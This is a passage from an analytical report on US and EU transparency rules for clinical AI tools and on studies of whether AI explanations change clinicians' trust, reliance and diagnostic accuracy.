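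ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, far fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed to remove. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, as the hospital association had asked, but removed all the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut companies' costs and support innovation.

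Hospitals and clinicians had objected that removing standard disclosures would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives ONC's reply to the broader complaint that deregulation moves costs to providers. ONC said customers probably already pay for the affected functions, and separate charges would at least let them see the price. But it also assumed software companies would invest their savings instead of lowering prices. This reply addresses only costs, not how a hospital would learn whose data a model was trained on if the seller refused to say.

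ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Its next proposal, HTI-6, could appear before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether it will include new disclosure requirements.

### What the missing usage records show

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often clinicians or administrators view source attributes. ONC may therefore be right that public evidence is lacking, but that is weak evidence that nobody uses the attributes.

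How much the silence matters depends on how likely someone would have been to publish evidence of use. Suppose it was equally likely at the start that hospitals used the labels and that they didn't. If they did, suppose there was a 20% chance that evidence would have become public by December 2025. After a year with no such evidence, the chance that hospitals use the labels is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 44%

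The lack of evidence lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. If evidence had been 90% likely to appear, the same calculation would give 9%, and ONC's argument would be strong.

The lower figure seems closer to the truth. Hospitals have little reason to announce that a committee has read a label, and researchers had less than a year to study the subject. The Michigan team's test of the Epic model appeared about two years after the last hospital stay it covered. The companies' letter describing their users dates from April 2025, less than four months after the labels arrived. The companies also had an interest in the answer because they bore the cost of the requirement.

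It was probably possible to count how often people used source attributes. In the same proposal, ONC quotes usage figures for a function that helps clinicians reconcile a patient's records from several sources. Epic's customers used it to reconcile 66 million medications in 2024. ONC gives no comparable figure for source attributes. Such figures may become harder to find, because they came from companies' reports on testing their products in real use, and the final rule limits those reports to software connections that let programs exchange data.

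Even a good usage log could understate a label's effect. Suppose a hospital is considering buying the fictional sepsis model, and the six members of its purchasing committee open the label. They see that the training data include very few people on dialysis, so they decide to switch the alarm off for those patients. If none of the hospital's 2,000 clinicians ever opens the label, the log will show six readers, or 0.3% of those who could have looked, even though the label affected the care of every dialysis patient in the hospital.

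ONC did consider this kind of use, since it mentioned administrators and organisations choosing tools. But the companies' report about time and technical background concerned people delivering care, so it is little evidence about a committee with weeks to decide. Most clinicians in the Dutch interviews relied on developers and review boards to assess a system for them, which is a reason to measure whether the boards read the label.

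A log also can't show whether a reader understood the label or acted on it. The evidence on whether people act is somewhat less favourable to labels. Many organisations were still using the original Epic sepsis model eight months after the rule took effect, although its flaws had been public since 2021. Some may have kept it because the new version needs tuning on local data, or because they had found settings that worked. Still, years of published criticism hadn't persuaded them to switch, so a label written by the seller is unlikely to have much more effect.

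The evidence from California doesn't settle the matter either. The attorney general's inquiry began more than two years before the labels existed. According to the letter, providers told the office that clear information from software companies was important. This and hospitals' complaints about secretive sellers show that they wanted information, but not whether they used it once they had it. In the Dutch interviews, too, what people asked for differed from what they preferred to read.

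A proper test would give the source attributes for tools under consideration to a randomly chosen half of a group of hospital committees. Researchers would then compare which tools the two halves rejected, restricted or tested on their own patients. The test would be cheap compared with the $3 billion ONC had hoped to save, and ONC could have started it when the rule took effect.

### Labels without a federal requirement

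The final rule still allows labels. ONC says companies don't have to remove a function when its certification requirement is dropped, so the screens built for source attributes may remain. But companies don't have to update what those screens show, and an old label could be worse than none if a new version of the model uses different data. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, although a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

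The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, offers a voluntary alternative called the applied model card. The California letter cites the coalition's March 2025 survey of its members, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. Members of the coalition probably care more about transparency than most people, and they may rate it as important without reading what is disclosed.

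The letter also says that the coalition deployed its cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. That is a small share of the country's several hundred health systems. The figure is hard to interpret because the letter dates the deployment to later in 2025 but cites a blog post from early March. The letter doesn't report how many tools had a card or how many people opened one.

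A label can also be false. In 2024, Texas settled with a healthcare AI company over what the state described as false claims about its products. Unless a hospital checks the claims on a voluntary card against local records, it has to trust that the company filled the card in accurately.

### The FDA's test of independent review

A different US law, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, gives some developers a reason to explain their software. Decision-support software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device under the Act if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

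Software that fails the test can still be legal, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate it as a device. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on applying the test. The guidance recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. They should describe the data well enough for a clinician to judge whether the patients resemble her own. The software should also flag the current patient's missing or unexpected values. For the man with the chest infection, it would alert the physician that nobody had measured his lactate.

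In its revised guidance, the FDA is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A physician could check the fictional sepsis model's arithmetic in a minute, but its alarm would probably still count as a device. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA gave an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device, and warned that clinicians may not have time to review the basis of a recommendation in an emergency. The exemption from device status covers only software for health professionals, so tools for patients can't use it.

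The test is whether the software lets clinicians review the basis of a prediction, so a developer doesn't have to show that they actually do. The exemption assumes that clinicians can do this, which seems to conflict with ONC's reasoning. If most clinicians lack the time or background to use a plain-language label, many of them presumably can't review the basis of a prediction either.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

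The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it calls high-risk, including AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Much clinical decision-support software falls into this group. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems clear enough for the deployer, usually the hospital, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and limits. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups of patients, the input data it needs, and relevant facts about the training data.

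Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal effects or similarly serious consequences that the person considers harmful. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article covers only systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency triage of patients and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not medical devices in general. A patient sent home because of a hospital's sepsis score might therefore have no right to an explanation under this article, unless the hospital used the score for triage.

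An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the right it grants depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the classification rules seem to have been postponed too.

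### Which questions the rules cover

The rules differ in which of a user's questions they help to answer.

| Rule | Whose data did it learn from? | What does the prediction assume? | What if an input changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1 source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | Yes, for the whole dataset | Partly: purpose and limits, but not values filled in for one patient | Not required |
| FDA guidance on independent review | Yes, as a recommendation | Yes, as a recommendation, including missing values | Not required |
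| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Where appropriate | Partly: purpose, limits and required inputs | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Partly: the system's role in the decision | Not required |

Developers can satisfy most of these rules with fixed text, and none requires them to let a physician filter the training data down to men on dialysis. Article 86 comes closest to a what-if query, since a hospital could explain a triage decision by stating which different value would have changed it, but the Act doesn't require this. A law requiring sliders would be risky unless it also required a coverage check and a warning about treatment effects. For now, a hospital that wants its physicians to be able to change inputs has to make that a condition of purchase.

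## Effects on trust

Most studies of whether explanations make clinicians trust a model more have used fixed displays that the clinician can't question. Some explanations raised trust, and others lowered it or made no difference. The results depend partly on how researchers measured trust.

### How researchers measure trust

The simplest measure of trust is a single rating. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) used one in an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, where clinicians rated how much they trusted the AI's suggestion after each image. Longer questionnaires combine several answers, so one misread question matters less. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) included a questionnaire in which dermatologists rated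 five statements such as "I believe in the system".

Such ratings may measure agreement rather than trust. In the breast cancer experiment, clinicians also rated how far they agreed with each suggestion, and these ratings correlated strongly with their trust ratings (0.85). Many clinicians may have reported trusting a suggestion simply because they would have made the same diagnosis.

Some researchers just ask people whether an explanation increased their trust. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report "increases trust" in a model's reading of heart rhythms. But the study had no comparison group that saw the readings without the report, and the question's wording encouraged agreement.

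Even a well-measured rise in trust can be good or bad, as the earlier example of the experienced physician and the novice showed. Whether it is good depends on which predictions people trust more. Suppose clinicians use three invented displays and rate their trust from 1 to 5 for equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

| Display | Trust when the model is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average |
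|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Explanation A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Explanation B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

An explanation can raise clinicians' average trust in a model by making every prediction more convincing, including the wrong ones. An explanation that helps clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones can raise trust in the right ones and lower it in the wrong ones, leaving the average unchanged. A researcher who compared only the averages would then report that this second explanation had no effect on trust. Few of the studies below report trust separately for right and wrong predictions.

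DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study of primary-care physicians and laypeople which suggests that AI explanations can do more harm than good in some situations.

### What the early studies found

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. The reviewers screened 778 articles published by March 2023 and found only 10 that qualified. Five reported that explanations raised trust, and two that they could raise or lower it. The other three found no effect, although one of these reached no clear conclusion. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be moderate or moderate to high in all 10.

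The five positive results are weaker evidence than you would expect from five studies. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan about explanations and found that those who considered AI results easier to understand were more inclined to trust them, but this could be because people who already like AI find it easier to understand. Another asked pathology specialists whether explanations had increased their trust, the same kind of question the cardiologists answered, and about 70% agreed. A third study didn't report how many clinicians took part. Some of the negative evidence is just as weak, since the inconclusive study involved only two physicians.

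In a larger experiment in the review, 223 physicians read X-rays with and without marks that explained the advice. The marks had little or no effect on trust but improved the accuracy of physicians who were not radiologists, so an explanation can be useful without increasing trust in the system.

All ten studies measured trust as a reasoned judgement of how clear or capable a system seemed. Only two also considered feelings based on past experience, although the nurses and physicians Schwartz and colleagues interviewed had formed their opinions of a warning score largely by using it. None of the ten assessed how much trust would have been appropriate.

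### Lower trust with better answers

A later experiment shows how far trust and accuracy can diverge. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues recruited 121 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each clinician judged eight cases from a short description and a photograph of the throat. For the first four, they saw the Modified Centor Score, a standard rule that estimates the chance of strep throat from age and four signs and symptoms. For the last four, they saw a mock AI's prediction with one of three kinds of supporting information.

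One group saw the AI's performance figures, such as its sensitivity (the share of strep cases it detects), beside the same figures for a rapid strep test. The second saw a chart of how much redness, pus and other features had contributed to the prediction. The third saw photographs of similar throats and of throats with the opposite diagnosis. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

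| Support | Trust | Strep cases identified | Cases without strep identified | Cases without strep sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor Score | 4.95 | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| AI with performance characteristics | 4.65 | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 4.62 | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| AI with examples | 4.82 | 62% | 90% | 40% |

Participants trusted the AI significantly less than the Centor Score when they saw its performance characteristics or feature contributions, but not when they saw examples. Yet they identified far more strep cases with any of the AI displays. They also requested more tests for people without strep with the two less trusted displays, which suggests that they really did doubt the AI and weren't just rating it low on a questionnaire.

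Participants' doubts were unwarranted in these cases, because the researchers had made sure the AI was always right. But participants didn't know this, and it was reasonable to prefer a familiar rule that professional bodies endorse to a system that was new to them.

The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence that such an AI would be better than the Centor Score. The AI display stated "positive" or "negative" and was always correct, whereas the score put the chance of strep at only 11% to 17% for the patients who had it, so a participant who answered "negative" was reasonably interpreting the screen.

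The study also doesn't show that performance figures lower trust. No group saw the AI's prediction without supporting information, and trust didn't differ significantly between the three AI displays. Participants may have trusted the AI less than the Centor Score because it was new to them, regardless of the information shown with its predictions. But they rated their understanding lower with the performance characteristics (4.68) than with the Centor Score (5.20), although these figures are a standard part of a model's label. The Dutch clinicians also had trouble understanding the AUC.

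### Richer explanations

Rezaeian and colleagues tested whether trust grows as an AI display gives more explanation. Their 28 participants, mostly radiologists, first diagnosed ten breast images without AI, then ten more with each of four versions of the display. The first version gave only a diagnosis (healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour), and each later version added information to the previous one. The table compares each later version with the first.

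| Addition to the display | Change in trust (5-point scale) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each diagnosis | −0.05 | +0.5 |
| Location of the tumour | +0.06 | −7.3 |
| Areas of high and low confidence | −0.15 | −6.8 |

None of the changes in trust was statistically significant, but both falls in accuracy were. Clinicians also found the fullest display harder to understand than the simplest one and took longer to decide with it. The researchers conclude that the simplest display was the best of the four.

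That conclusion is uncertain because everyone saw the versions in the same order, from the simplest to the fullest. Accuracy may have fallen because people were tired by the last ten images, or because those images were more difficult. But if practice improved their diagnoses, the fall caused by the fuller versions could be larger than the measured one.

Trust did rise in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025). The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision, saw the software's advice, and could then change it. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. The order varied between participants, which avoids the main weakness of the breast cancer experiment.

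The researchers measured acceptance of the advice by how far people moved towards it. This is called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends four and she settles on three, the weight is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. Among doctors in specialist training, the average weight rose from 0.51 with the advice alone to 0.59 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. Their trust scores also rose, from 25.7 to 28.8 and 31.0.

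The clinical explanation made clinicians more trusting and more willing to change their decisions. Whether that would help patients depends on how often the advice was better than their first plans, which neither score measures. The version with the clinical explanation also included the SHAP chart, so the study can't show whether the explanation would have worked as well alone.

The two experiments may have had different results because the clinical explanation included an interpretation of the chart, while the breast cancer displays left readers with more to interpret. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) also found that explanations resembling a specialist's raised trust. But the experiments involved different tasks, models and clinicians, and an explanation in familiar language may persuade people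 without informing them.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested a model's explanations with ten sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations increased the sonographers' confidence but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or their reliance on it. With only ten people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

### Four types of explanation compared

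Naiseh and colleagues (2023) compared several types of explanation with no explanation, using a task closer to ordinary clinical decision support. Medical professionals used a mock-up of a familiar prescribing tool to confirm or reject each prescription based on the patient's profile and the AI's recommendation, which was sometimes wrong (Lu, *Clinical decision support*).

The explanations were local (reasons for one recommendation), global (how the model worked in general), example-based (similar cases) or counterfactual.

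According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the 41 participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two types of explanation, but didn't consider the system more competent when they saw them. Participants were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot wrong recommendations. This pattern resembles explanation A in the invented table, and it is a better reason for caution than a low trust score would be.

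An earlier study by the same team suggests how this happens. In it, 16 physicians and pharmacists thought aloud as they used explanations. Some skipped the explanations because they were long, seemed redundant or delayed a decision. Others misunderstood them or looked only for confirmation of what they already thought. Haas and colleagues likewise report that many participants in the German heart-failure interviews approved of the SHAP chart because it matched their clinical experience. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and the chart showed that it did.

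Checking whether the top-ranked inputs are plausible is a sensible way to catch gross errors. If the chart had ranked hair colour first, the cardiologist would have been right to distrust it. But a wrong prediction can also have plausible reasons listed, since NT-proBNP may be the most important input whether or not the patient's heart failure is about to get worse.

### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

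If trust scores predicted behaviour well, researchers could use them as an easier alternative to observing clinicians. Küper and colleagues tested whether they do with 223 dermatologists, who averaged 15 years in the specialty. Each rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could move the slider. The AI was wrong about five images. Afterwards, participants completed the five-statement trust questionnaire.

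Dermatologists with higher trust scores moved their ratings further towards the AI's, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved.

The paper gives much higher figures for how well trust explained appropriate reliance. It puts them at 24.1% for switching to the AI's answer when it was right, and 21% for keeping one's own answer when the AI was wrong. Barbu and colleagues repeat the first of these as "up to 24%". But the figures don't fit the test statistics printed beside them. The share of variation explained can be recovered from the F statistic and its degrees of freedom:

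R² = F / (F + degrees of freedom)

This gives 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) = 5.9% for the first and 10.2 / (10.2 + 222) = 4.4% for the second. The square roots of these shares are about 0.24 and 0.21, so the reported percentages of variation are probably correlations. Trust was a weak predictor in all three analyses.

In the two results on appropriate reliance, dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its correct answers but less likely to keep their own correct answers when it was wrong. When the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist ended with a wrong answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%).

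If a new interface raised trust enough for people to follow the AI in another 10% of both kinds of case, they would gain about 138 correct answers and lose about 57. For this AI and these images, that is a net gain of 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions. With an AI that was wrong more often, the same increase in trust could have lowered accuracy.

The correlation doesn't prove that raising trust would have this effect. Participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had followed it. The AI gave no explanations, so the study also can't show how explanations affect the link between trust and reliance.

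### When explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently without either being wrong. The fixed display for the man with the chest infection listed what each input added to z, which in effect compares his values with zero. SHAP normally compares them with the average patient. In the fictional training data, lactate averages 1.8 and heart rate 90. If age averages 65, the two methods give these scores.

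| Input | Compared with zero | Compared with the average patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age 70 | 0.03 × 70 = 2.1 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 |
| Heart rate 100 | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 |
| Lactate 2.0 | 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |

Age ranks first in one column and last in the other, even though both explain the same 25% risk for the same patient and model. The second column is more useful to a physician because the first uses a heart rate of zero as its baseline, which no patient has. With more complicated models, methods also disagree because they use different approximations, and it is harder to tell which one to prefer.

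Rahman and her colleagues showed this kind of disagreement to the 14 Australian intensive-care clinicians they interviewed, half of them doctors and half nurses. The clinicians looked at two patients whose deterioration the tool had correctly predicted, each with two lists of the three main factors. For the first patient, the top factor on one list was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's early-warning alarm, and the other list left it out. For the second, both lists included the right sign but ranked it differently.

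This didn't much concern them as long as the alert was accurate. But the researchers deliberately used only accurate predictions, and on a real shift nobody knows yet whether an alert is accurate. A list that leaves out the patient's most abnormal vital sign could be a useful warning there. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would treat it as one, or whether they would lose trust after seeing several such lists.

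The clinicians also said explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once people have learned from experience whether it is useful. Six said explanations were more useful for complicated patients or decisions. If the clinicians are right about new tools, single-session experiments measure trust when explanations have the most influence, and the effects may fade after a few months on a ward.

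A what-if query avoids one source of disagreement because the user chooses the comparison. If the physician changes the man's lactate from 2.0 to 3.0, any software that runs the model correctly will give the same new risk. But to find out which input matters most this way, she first has to decide how much to change each one.

### Interfaces that users can question

All the experiments described so far in this section used fixed displays. Even the counterfactuals, such as those that lowered trust in Lee and Chew's stroke study, were ready-made. Reading a scenario the software chose is different from thinking of a question and testing it.

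The evidence on interfaces that accept questions is much more limited. Barbu and colleagues compared a chat with a dashboard, but users could question the model through both, so the equal trust ratings can't show whether being able to ask questions changes trust. Most participants in Samimi and colleagues' study said that scientific evidence had increased their trust, but the study had no comparison group.

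In principle, letting users question a model could lower their trust when they trust it too much. A fixed chart usually lists reasons for the prediction, whereas a what-if query can return a surprising answer. One such answer, about smoking, made a participant less confident in the diabetes-risk display.

Sensible answers can also create unwarranted trust. The physician might raise the man's lactate with the slider, see the predicted risk rise, and conclude that the model is sound. The risk would rise in the same way if the developers had labelled sepsis from billing codes, and moving the slider wouldn't reveal that. Barbu and colleagues cite a warning that fluent chat replies may also hide a model's limits.

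### Training data and assumptions

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 82% considered information on datasets and populations essential or highly important for trusting AI. More gave that rating to information on accuracy (91%) and limitations (90%), and about as many gave it to the intended purpose (81%). Only a quarter of the dermatologists were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer. The survey didn't test whether receiving this information would change how much they trusted AI.

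Anik and Bunt's experiment is still the closest to a test of training-data provenance. Its participants, who were not clinicians, trusted non-medical systems less when the training data were flawed. The performance characteristics in the strep throat study covered one part of a typical label, how well the AI worked, but did not describe the patients whose data it was trained on.

There is even less evidence on stated assumptions. The French survey about missing values covered what doctors found helpful, not whether they trusted the prediction. Küper and colleagues told the dermatologists at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, which is the kind of fact a label would contain. Because they told everyone, their results can't show whether that information raised or lowered trust.

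## Effects on decisions

Researchers test whether a model improves clinicians' decisions by recording what the clinicians decide before and after they see its output, because a trust score can't show this.

### Counting switches in both directions

Researchers need to count changed decisions separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as Küper and colleagues did in their study of dermatologists. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a group of physicians using it gets these results.

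| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians right at first | 720 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 780 (78%) |
| Physicians right after seeing the AI | 774 (86%) | 40 (40%) | 814 (81.4%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 81.4%, but physicians now avoid only 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes, compared with the 60 they would have avoided on their own. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would miss this, because the AI is right nine times as often as it is wrong, and the gains in the cases it gets right outweigh the added errors.

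The gain also depends on how accurate the AI is. The AI raises physicians' accuracy by 6 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if it is right in more than 77% of cases. At a hospital where the same AI was right in 70% of cases, physicians who behaved the same way would make 18 fewer correct decisions per 1,000.

Two rates describe these changes more precisely. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, define them like this:

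relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer / all wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

In the example, the first rate is 54 / 180 = 30% and the second is 40 / 60 = 67%, assuming nobody changed an answer in any other way. Ideally both would be 100%. A physician who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

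A study can measure over-reliance only if some of the model's predictions are wrong. Gomez and colleagues used only correct advice in their strep throat study, so it couldn't measure over-reliance. To find out what an explanation or a slider adds, researchers also have to show other participants the same prediction without it. Asking participants for an answer before they see the prediction may change their behaviour, because people tend to defend an answer they have already given. It also differs from practice on a ward, where the alarm often sounds before the physician has formed an opinion.

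### A fixed display against an interactive one

In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) built and compared two interfaces for SepsisVision, a system that predicts the risk of sepsis. One showed a fixed summary of the most important inputs with a clinical interpretation in words, and the other let users query the model in several ways. Most studies of trust left out this comparison.

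Six physicians, seven nurses or paramedics and four other health professionals used both interfaces, in varying order, and assessed three patients with each. In each set of three, the AI was right about two patients and wrong about one, either raising a false alarm or missing a case. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Result | Fixed display | Interactive display |
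|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions after seeing the AI | 72.5% (37 of 51) | 74.5% (38 of 51) |
| Participants who resisted the wrong prediction | 65% (11 of 17) | 47% (8 of 17) |
| Those with intensive-care experience | 86% (6 of 7) | 86% (6 of 7) |
| Those with less experience | 50% (5 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 85.9 | 71.3 |

The number of correct decisions differed by one between the two interfaces. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.7 points in favour of the fixed display to 17.6 points in favour of the interactive one, so a large advantage for either remains possible.

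Participants moved towards the AI's answer, so their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Accuracy fell most, by 40 percentage points, when the interactive display raised a false alarm, but only some of the 17 participants saw that combination.

The interactive display may have matched the fixed one on accuracy, even though fewer people resisted the AI's errors, because it made people follow the AI more often in general. If everyone who resisted the wrong prediction also decided correctly, participants were right in 26 of the 34 other cases with the fixed display and in 30 of 34 with the interactive one. Following the AI more often would then have helped in four cases and hurt in three.

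The study's most striking result is the difference by experience, which comes from three people. Of the ten less experienced participants, five resisted the wrong prediction with the fixed display and two did with the interactive one. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. Even if nobody changed in the opposite direction, three changes would all go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers also counted automation bias, meaning deference to the computer's mistakes, and found it in four people with the fixed display and five with the interactive one, a difference of one person.

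The interfaces differed in more than whether they accepted queries. Only the fixed one included a clinical interpretation by default, and a sentence explaining the inputs may have helped less experienced nurses notice that the prediction didn't fit the patient. An interactive display with the same sentence might have worked as well.

### Questioning the evidence behind a risk curve

AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, predicts the risk of death for people on dialysis and the risk of premature birth. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system with 16 clinicians, including nurses and medical students. AICare shows the patient's risk as a curve over past visits. Users can point to a visit to see the values behind the risk, or select a blood test to overlay its past results on the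 curve. A language model writes a short summary with advice. Users can't yet change an input and rerun the prediction, but the researchers plan to add this feature.

Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same kind of record, which included no prediction. Any difference could therefore come from AICare's prediction, its charts, its written summary or the ability to explore them.

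The researchers compared accuracy for only eight clinicians, all at one hospital. The clinicians made 29 correct decisions out of 40 (72.5%) with AICare and 25 out of 40 (62.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.62). Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors, a drop of two correct decisions out of 15.

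This may not support the SepsisVision result, even though the less experienced people seem to have done worse with an interactive tool in both studies. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years of experience, but their list of participants shows only one such person at that hospital. The group sizes add up if the other two "juniors" were nurses with more than ten years of experience, in which case the comparison is mostly between doctors and nurses.

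The same doubt applies to the best evidence that interactive tools encourage people to check. In screen recordings of 12 participants, the nine seniors pointed at the risk curve to inspect a particular visit 2.1 times on average, and the three juniors 0.6 times. The seniors also looked further down the list of risk factors and moved more often between past and current values. The researchers call this "adversarial verification" because the seniors seemed to be testing the model's logic. One chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison" with her own thinking.

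Some of this checking found errors. The written summary once flagged a digestive disease in a patient whose record gave its value as zero, and a chief physician said a doctor can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. The system's emphasis on sodium prompted another participant, who normally watched albumin and potassium, to reconsider her habits, though nobody knows whether that made her more accurate.

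Confidence rose significantly, from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, but accuracy did not rise significantly. The two results are not quite comparable, because all 16 people rated their confidence but only eight were included in the accuracy result. In the SepsisVision study, confidence also rose, from 3.29 to 3.67, after people saw the AI's output in the interactive display, without a matching gain in accuracy.

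### When the explanation is there but the prediction is wrong

A much larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, tested whether fixed explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). Participants read nine written cases and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models.

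*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not prevent the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes biased AI models whose explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was evidence that something was wrong, but seeing it did not restore the accuracy clinicians had lost when using the models.

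A what-if query might expose this kind of bias in a model that takes age as an input. If a physician changed a patient's age from 81 to 79 and the prediction jumped, she would have good reason to distrust it. But she would first have to suspect that age was the problem. The clinicians in the trial saw a clue on the screen without having to ask, and the clue didn't help them.

Explanations can also improve a system's reputation without changing its users' behaviour. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) asked 32 physicians in Vienna to imagine a shortage of intensive-care beds during the pandemic. The physicians read the records of 59 real patients and estimated each one's chance of survival. They then saw an AI's estimate, revised their own, and chose between intensive and palliative care.

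The physicians used what they believed were two AI systems. Both gave the same estimate for a given patient, but one also showed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate, with values that the researchers had generated at random.

The weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the AI's estimate, had a median of 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that was not significant. The physicians didn't move at all in 30% of cases, and typically moved halfway in the rest. When the researchers later asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered rated the one with the chart 7 out of 10 and the one without it 4 out of 10.

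Reassuringly, a meaningless chart didn't make the physicians follow the advice more closely. Laxar and colleagues suggest that some physicians doubted the chart's contents and that time pressure kept others from studying it. We can learn little from this result about good explanations, which might have changed the physicians' decisions. But it does show how misleading a trust score collected afterwards can be.

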